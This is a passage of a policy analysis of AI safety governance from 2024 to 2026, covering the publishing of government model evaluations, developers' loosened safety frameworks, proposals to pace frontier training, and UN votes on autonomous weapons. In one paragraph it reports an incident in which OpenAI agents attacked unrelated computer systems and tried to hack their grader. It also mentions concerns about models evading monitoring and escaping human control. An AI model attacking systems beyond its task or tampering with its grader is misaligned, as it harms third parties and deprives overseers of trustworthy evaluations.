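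The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two had reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, based on a letter it had seen.

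### Did the White House stop CAISI from publishing?

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. *Transformer* also reported in July that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

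Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the halt. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

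NIST's own pages show that this is too sweeping.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 9 June | The *Wall Street Journal* reports the pause |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | CAISI and AISI publish a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 |
| After 14 August | CAISI publishes an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 |
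| Autumn | The centre publishes guidance on handling incidents during training and testing |
| 24 November | The centre publishes draft guidance on measuring "uplift" |

Officials probably did order a pause, since several news organisations reported one and no assessment appeared for over five weeks. But it had ended for Chinese models by 17 July, when NIST (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2. One finding favoured the model, which seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models with downloadable weights.

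The centre also still publishes evaluation methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks the public to comment on a draft guide to studies of uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's chances of doing something they would otherwise struggle to do. If 20 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 35 in 100 can with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

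No assessment devoted to an American model has appeared since June, but the last clear example on NIST's list is the joint test of o1 from December 2024, before Trump took office. The list includes only a handful of evaluations from the period in which CAISI completed more than 40. CAISI was therefore keeping most of its results private well before the reported order, and the pause may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

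The assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish, as appropriate, how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and CAISI did so for DeepSeek. Khanna cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations omitted these findings. The omission suggests that officials were not only trying to shield American companies, because findings about Chinese propaganda would not have embarrassed any of them.

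Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### The international network

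The international network through which governments cooperate on AI testing has also dropped "safety" from its name. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. By early 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

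The new name drops "safety" but does not add "security". It describes the network's work fairly well, which includes agreeing on good practice for automated tests, though measuring a model well does not commit anyone to act on the result. A government that dislikes the word "safety" can also stay in a network about measurement, as the United States did.

### What secrecy costs

Governments have good reasons to keep some tests secret. Developers can train their models to do well on a public benchmark, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might teach criminals to do the same. Companies are also more likely to share an unreleased model if they trust the testers to protect it. Budd accepted much of this and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted CAISI's research published where possible.

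*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), the two institutes' joint report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what readers gain from openness. It describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

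Without the report's details, the news that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could take over a company's network on its own might cause panic. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in. From the model's one success in ten attempts, readers can calculate a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate of under 1% to about 45%. Two American models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, a difference much too small to rank them by.

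When results are secret, outsiders cannot do these calculations, spot a setup error like AISI's, or try the method on another model. A hospital that wants to know which model is safe to use learns nothing from them. Allied governments are also worse off, since it was unclear in August whether any of them would count as "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith", and the public would have to accept secret test results on that kind of faith.

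The need to protect methods also cannot fully explain the lack of reports on American models. The institutes tested both Kimi K3 and American models on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none, but the institutes did not name the American models in their written findings. Publishing a named American model's score on a public benchmark would not expose a secret test. It might embarrass a company or show criminals which model to use, although AISI evidently thought it could name OpenAI's models safely.

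### Erosion, continuity or strengthening?

Carvao (2025) saw the American renaming as a sign of erosion, describing a move from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The secret framework and the silence about American models since then support him on accountability. Neither institute's stated remit includes bias any longer, which supports the charge that governments now look for fewer kinds of harm. Carvao's case is weaker on long-term risk, because AISI funds research on it and CAISI kept Christiano.

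Others thought that little but the institute's name had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The test of o1 supports this, since even in 2024 the two institutes were mainly looking for dangerous skills. The switch from "AI" to "SI" in 2026 is another reason not to read too much into names. But the institute's work has changed too, since it no longer publishes on American models and has orders to resist foreign regulation.

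There is a case that safety norms have strengthened, based on CAISI's access to developers and its political backing. CAISI had agreements with two American developers in 2024 and with five in 2026, and the NSA now formally helps decide which models need attention. Some members of Congress want to write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The government has also shown that it can hold models back. By July 2026 it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whereas neither institute could block a release in 2023.

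That power did not come from CAISI's tests, though. According to *Transformer*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among Trump's advisers. In their safety reports on these models, the developers credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

The answer therefore differs between the two countries. Britain's institute has stopped working on one kind of harm but otherwise seems stronger than before, and it publishes uncomfortable results. The American government examines more models than it did in 2024, but for fewer kinds of harm, and it tells the public less about the American ones. The expectation that governments examine frontier models has grown stronger in the United States, while the expectation that they look for a broad range of harms has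 weakened. Security pressure explains the NSA's role and the classified benchmarks well, but the change of government better explains the decision to drop bias and Lutnick's attack on regulation.

A breakdown of the 40-odd evaluations would help most in deciding between these views. If most were careful tests of unreleased American models for biological, cyber and control risks, the American institute is still doing its original job, but privately. The count is little evidence either way if most were quick checks of Chinese models. It would also help to know whether a CAISI finding has ever delayed a release or made a developer fix something, since testing that never affects a decision is a weak safeguard.

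The text of the framework would show whether the review is limited to hacking, as the order suggests, or quietly now also covers other dangers. If the centre published a critical report on a named American model, it would be much harder to argue that closer ties to the White House had silenced the centre.

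## Whether promises to hold back dangerous AI have weakened

A government can test a model and find it dangerous, but the developer usually decides what happens next. Developers state what they promise to do in their safety frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. By the end of that year, however, the leaders of Anthropic and another developer were asking for limits on the whole industry, and the NSA had reportedly asked both companies to stop part of their research.

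### How a safety framework works

A typical framework has four parts. It sets a capability threshold, meaning something a model might be able to do that would make it much more dangerous. It describes a test for that capability and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold. It also states what the company promises to do if those safeguards are missing.

Suppose the threshold is whether a model can guide someone with basic training through making a dangerous virus. To test for this, the company removes the model's safeguards, gives it laboratory planning tasks and asks biologists to judge the answers. If the model does well, the company has to protect the model's weights from theft and add filters that block such requests. If testers can easily get around the filters, the company holds the model back until it has fixed them.

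A company loses money and time when it holds back an AI system. It also sets the threshold, designs the test and judges the safeguards, so it can avoid these losses by being lenient about any of the three.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the start of 2024, holding back dangerous AI was closer to the policy of two firms than to a norm. That changed on 21 May, when sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. No Chinese company had joined the White House commitments of 2023.

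Signatories to the AI Seoul Summit commitments promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. In the most extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below a threshold, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. They made no exception for competitors' actions. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, welcomed the promise to halt. More organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments.

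The promise had a large gap because each company wrote its own framework, so it had a lot of say over what counted as intolerable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed such policies, counted twelve developers with frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which dates from after May 2025. By that count, at least four of the original sixteen still had none. Even so, Seoul was the first time a large group of developers had publicly accepted that they should sometimes not build a model.

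### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

OpenAI added an exception eleven months later. In the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, the company reduced the areas of risk it tracked from four to three, dropping persuasion. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It set itself four conditions for doing so:

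- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The third condition restricts OpenAI less than it seems to. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second model with the same ability adds little to the overall risk, so the condition is easiest to meet in the situation the clause is for. The fourth condition allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 60%, OpenAI could go down to 70% and still be the more protective of the two. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's lower level to justify weakening its own safeguards.

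One reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a model protects nobody from a danger already on the market. A company that announces its exception in advance, with conditions, is also easier to hold to account than one that quietly ignores its rules. But Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

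### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this could result in "a world that is less safe", according to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*. Anthropic could still pause, but only if its leaders decide that certain conditions hold.

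In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It pledged to publish safety roadmaps, issue risk reports every three to six months and at least match its competitors' safety efforts, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The new policy also has rules on choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July, has the same main parts, including an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

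Outsiders could check the old promise fairly easily by seeing whether a company that lacked a required safeguard stopped. Showing that Anthropic's leaders misjudged the conditions for a pause will be much harder. But a firm rule is of little use if the company expects to break it, and the public may still learn more from the risk reports than it knew before.

Many people reacted as they would to a broken norm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. He also asked whether anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. If companies were to abandon the norm one after another, the process would start with them asking that question.

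### Google keeps more general wording

Google has not obviously weakened its promises to hold back dangerous AI. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions, dated from 17 May 2024 to 17 April 2026. The second came out on 4 February 2025, the day Google deleted its ban on weapons work.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes itself as a set of protocols that aim "to address severe risks". On its web page, the company promises to "prepare proactive mitigation plans" and to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". This wording is much vaguer than the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, nevertheless judged the latest update an improvement, partly because it raised a security standard. The reviewers' main complaints were that the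 section on governance was thin and that the framework still relied on Google's internal judgment.

### Commercial rivals, China or the government?

OpenAI explained its clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and named no country. It could have been thinking of DeepSeek, whose model had alarmed American companies three months earlier, but the wording applies equally to an American competitor.

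In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that promises by one company alone no longer made sense when others were competing so hard. This argument is mostly about commercial rivals, though Anthropic also complained that officials had done too little to restrain the industry.

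Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum, but the timing is no evidence that the Pentagon had anything to do with the change. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the pause promise did not cover. As far as the court record shows, Hegseth did not ask Anthropic to change its scaling policy, and the company is very unlikely to have written a new one within hours.

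Rivalry with authoritarian states does appear in Anthropic's later reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued against stopping AI development altogether because AI has benefits, because he believes people can build it safely, and because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So a security argument limits how much restraint he will support, though in the same essay he asked for more than the law then required.

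### From promises to legal duties

While the companies were loosening their frameworks, lawmakers were making such frameworks compulsory. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that California, New York and the European Union all built their rules on such frameworks.

California's law, SB 53, was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

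California's SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises in their frameworks but lets them choose what to promise. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Once the law took effect, California could have sued Anthropic for breaking its old promise to pause. That legal duty ended when Anthropic removed the promise. The law may encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

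Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is close to what the Seoul signatories promised. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the code is a way to comply with the AI Act, which binds every developer that sells such models in Europe. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

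| | If safeguards fall short | Who judges | Can the company change the rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | It pauses | Anthropic | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | In extreme cases, the company does not develop or deploy the model | The company | Yes, but it breaks a joint promise |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | It holds back, unless a rival's release justifies an adjustment | OpenAI | Yes |
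| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | It pauses only if its leaders decide the conditions hold | Anthropic | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The company must do what its own framework says | The company, then the attorney general and the courts | Yes, if it publishes its reasons |
| EU code of practice | The company does not go ahead unless it finds the risk acceptable | The company, then the Commission | No, but it can leave the code and comply with the Act another way |

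In both places the company still makes the first judgment. What has changed is that a regulator can now dispute it.

### Proposals to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

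Amodei distinguished pacing AI development from halting it. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but spend long enough on each to make it safe, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that they did. Anthropic immediately committed to using such evaluators, but Amodei thought the other steps needed agreement between companies, and eventually between governments.

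On 30 November he suggested that a law might require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and might let the government block training or releases (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote the same day that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

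If these accounts are right, both companies held back in the same year that Anthropic dropped its promise to do so, and each chose when to stop and when to start again.

A shared limit needs a measurement that every company can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, after its first stage of training, about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7 if the logarithm is the natural one. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further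 transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specified milestone in monitoring what their models do.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on 4 December but doubted that loss was the right measure. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would reach the limit first, even though it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

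Kaplan had two further objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks models are more likely to pick up unintended behaviour. He would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover similarly concluded in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that such a limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing down.

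Kaplan's objections are technical, and OpenAI had itself suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. Verifying restraint may be the harder problem. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Commercial rivalry was again an obstacle, this time because Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

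Critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the rules and start-ups can't. From the other side, Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called a bill that Anthropic had taken to Congress "a bad joke". According to a Politico report he quotes, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Anthropic's old policy set a lower bar, since a dangerous capability without matching safeguards was enough to hold back a model, without proof that harm was imminent.

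Sacks's objection is weaker against Amodei's position on state law. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors would have little reason to ask for these terms. But by early December Congress had passed no such law.

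### The NSA and the cryptography research

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then asked them to pause this work, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

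On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not mention a request to pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

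If the reports are right, the usual roles were reversed. Security officials wanted companies to hold back, while the companies gave a version of the common argument against restraint, that rivals will get there anyway. The argument is stronger here than it was for Anthropic's scaling policy. A dangerous model exists only if someone builds it, but a flaw in a code exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and finding it early gives people time to switch to a safer code.

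The NSA also has its own reasons for wanting restraint. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it benefits when few people know about such weaknesses. It must have other concerns too, because on 2 December it publicly advised an immediate move to the newer standards, which would protect everyone's messages. But fear of Chinese theft leads to secrecy and small teams, and would not necessarily lead anyone to delay a model that might escape its developer's control.

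### Regressing, or changing form?

The term "norm regress" fits Anthropic's change well, because the company had done more than any other to establish the promise to pause and then publicly withdrew it. OpenAI had already made an exception to its own promise. The wider expectation that developers should sometimes hold back has survived in a different form. Both companies still endorse it, but they now want all developers to hold back together, with governments enforcing it. Only part of this has become law, and neither California nor the EU requires a company to pause at a fixed threshold.

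Security concerns explain little of why these promises weakened. OpenAI and Anthropic cited competition, and Anthropic also cited the lack of regulation. Fear of authoritarian rivals matters more to what happens next, because it is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full stop and has been President Trump's reason for resisting a slowdown. A promise to act together doesn't restrain anyone until the others agree. If that fear keeps Congress from acting, Anthropic will have given up a binding rule, and the one meant to replace it still won't exist.

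## Whether the change has spread, and who resists it

The torture ban weakened in the United States while most other governments continued to defend it, and AI norms could split in a similar way. American companies and agencies made most of the changes since 2024. Other governments have since been able to copy or oppose the American position at two AI summits, a conference on military AI and annual United Nations votes. Most of these meetings and votes concerned how states should behave, especially whether humans must control weapons that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence about developers' own bans on military work.

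### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs endorsed a declaration in Paris on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for very different reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reported that Britain agreed with much of the rest of the text and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

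The American government gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign the international AI declaration, Law Gazette noted. It reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

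Security therefore explains the British refusal better than the American one. Britain wanted more about security in the text, and three days after refusing, it renamed its AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson said he was not aware of the American position. There is no direct evidence that Britain was following the United States, although a government doing so would have been unlikely to admit it.

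The declaration would have committed the two countries to little more than an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that they also declined to back a separate statement in favour of restricting fully autonomous military systems and keeping human oversight in warfare. That refusal is more relevant to the norms discussed here, though it attracted much less attention.

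A year later both countries signed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries among the signatories, and the Indian portal Vikaspedia later put the total at 91 countries and organisations. China, Iran and Russia signed too. MeriTalk lists the declaration's seven "pillars", most of which, such as economic growth and AI for science, have little to do with safety. One is "secure and trusted AI", but the signatories made no concrete commitments under any of the seven.

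Roughly three times as many countries signed the New Delhi text as had signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, when governments warned of catastrophic harm. But the United States, Russia and Iran could all sign it without changing anything they did, so signing it is very little evidence of what they expect of each other. Fortune (2026) reported that leading AI companies also made two voluntary commitments at the summit. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for securing semiconductor supplies against Chinese competition. Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea were already members. The American view of AI as a contest with China evidently has some support abroad.

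### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also met three times to discuss Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries endorsed the outcome of the first meeting, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed that of the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration from the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, this was the first time that neither had supported a REAIM document.

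Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day. The total had risen to 40 by late February, and Spain's foreign ministry later listed 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Support has fallen since the Seoul summit, though by less than the first reports suggested. The list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia and had more reason than most to stay away.

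Signatories accept 20 principles, none of which is legally binding. They affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and training for operators. Governments are to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security".

These principles allow the use of AI in war. The declaration opens with the view that military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security" and then lists benefits such as better protection of civilians (REAIM, 2026). This is some evidence that one norm is replacing another, because the governments that signed accept military AI and are trying to agree on rules for its proper use, as a replacement norm would require.

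### UN votes on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. A resolution goes to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
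| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The committee figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for 2023, Human Rights Watch (2024) for 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) for 2025. In the full Assembly's first vote, in 2023, 152 states voted in favour, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The number was 163 in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

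In the 2025 committee vote, 92% of the 169 countries voting were in favour, compared with 91% the year before. The apparent fall in support from 166 countries to 156 comes from comparing the full Assembly in 2024 with the committee in 2025, where fewer countries voted.

The American position changed much more than the total. In December 2024 the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. A year later it voted against, together with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In 2024 Israel had abstained and Burundi had not voted against. Argentina began to abstain. Otherwise, few countries had moved in the American direction by then, so there was little sign of a wider move away from rules on these weapons. Estonia, India, Latvia, Lithuania,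 Romania and Ukraine all stopped abstaining.

The change of government explains fairly well why the United States switched its vote on autonomous weapons. But on the day of that vote, it also opposed a resolution against an arms race in outer space, joined only by Israel, so its vote on autonomous weapons may reflect a general dislike of such resolutions. The wording of the autonomous weapons resolution also differs from year to year, and the 2025 version referred to future negotiations.

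These votes are not binding. In 2025 the Assembly encouraged further talks and called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, to finish drafting the elements of an agreement. It also voted 167 to 5 to hold informal discussions on military AI in general, with the United States and Russia voting against.

A third resolution demanded human control over the command of nuclear weapons, including any systems that use AI. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* had called it and the general resolution "pioneering efforts" when the committee approved them. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against the nuclear resolution. Their votes don't show that they want machines to launch missiles, because as nuclear powers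 they may have objected to the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in the demand.

Some votes on AI have little to do with safety. On 25 November 2026, another UN committee approved a draft on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the European Union had objected, and that the dispute was over the UN's role. The EU regulates AI more strictly than most governments, so it can hardly have been objecting to regulation itself.

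### The talks in Geneva

A binding rule might come from the weapons convention. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that a conference in Geneva in November start negotiating a rulebook. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a deadline of the end of the year for this.

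The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026) that the word "negotiate" had disappeared from the text overnight, and so had "prohibitions and restrictions", at Russia's insistence. Russia and the United States resisted the most.

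Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one government can stop the other 127, and the members' failure to agree is poor evidence of what most of them want. The countries that favour a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did in the Oslo Process, which produced the ban on cluster munitions. Rauf thinks this depends on how the next two years go and on whether those countries have the political will. Such a treaty would not bind the main producers of autonomous weapons if they stayed out, but it might still have some effect on them. The land mine ban spread without the United States, and American officials still had to justify their position.

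### Warnings from London and Beijing

Two statements in November 2026 pointed towards more restraint. On 30 November Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails:

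- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on these four guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. So far the proposal commits only Britain, and mostly to preparatory work. He will chair a cabinet committee on AI, and AISI will publish draft international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. The latest budget also put £500 million into a package that includes frontier model testing, cyber defence and protection for public services. But he only asked AI companies to be transparent, and the one bill he promised to pass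 concerns the cyber security of essential services. None of the guardrails mentions armed forces.

The Chinese warning appeared in an essay published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an AI whose abilities grew explosively might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated this passage on 27 November. Qing Yuan also warns that an algorithm's mistake could escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene, and points out that international law does not settle who is guilty when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime.

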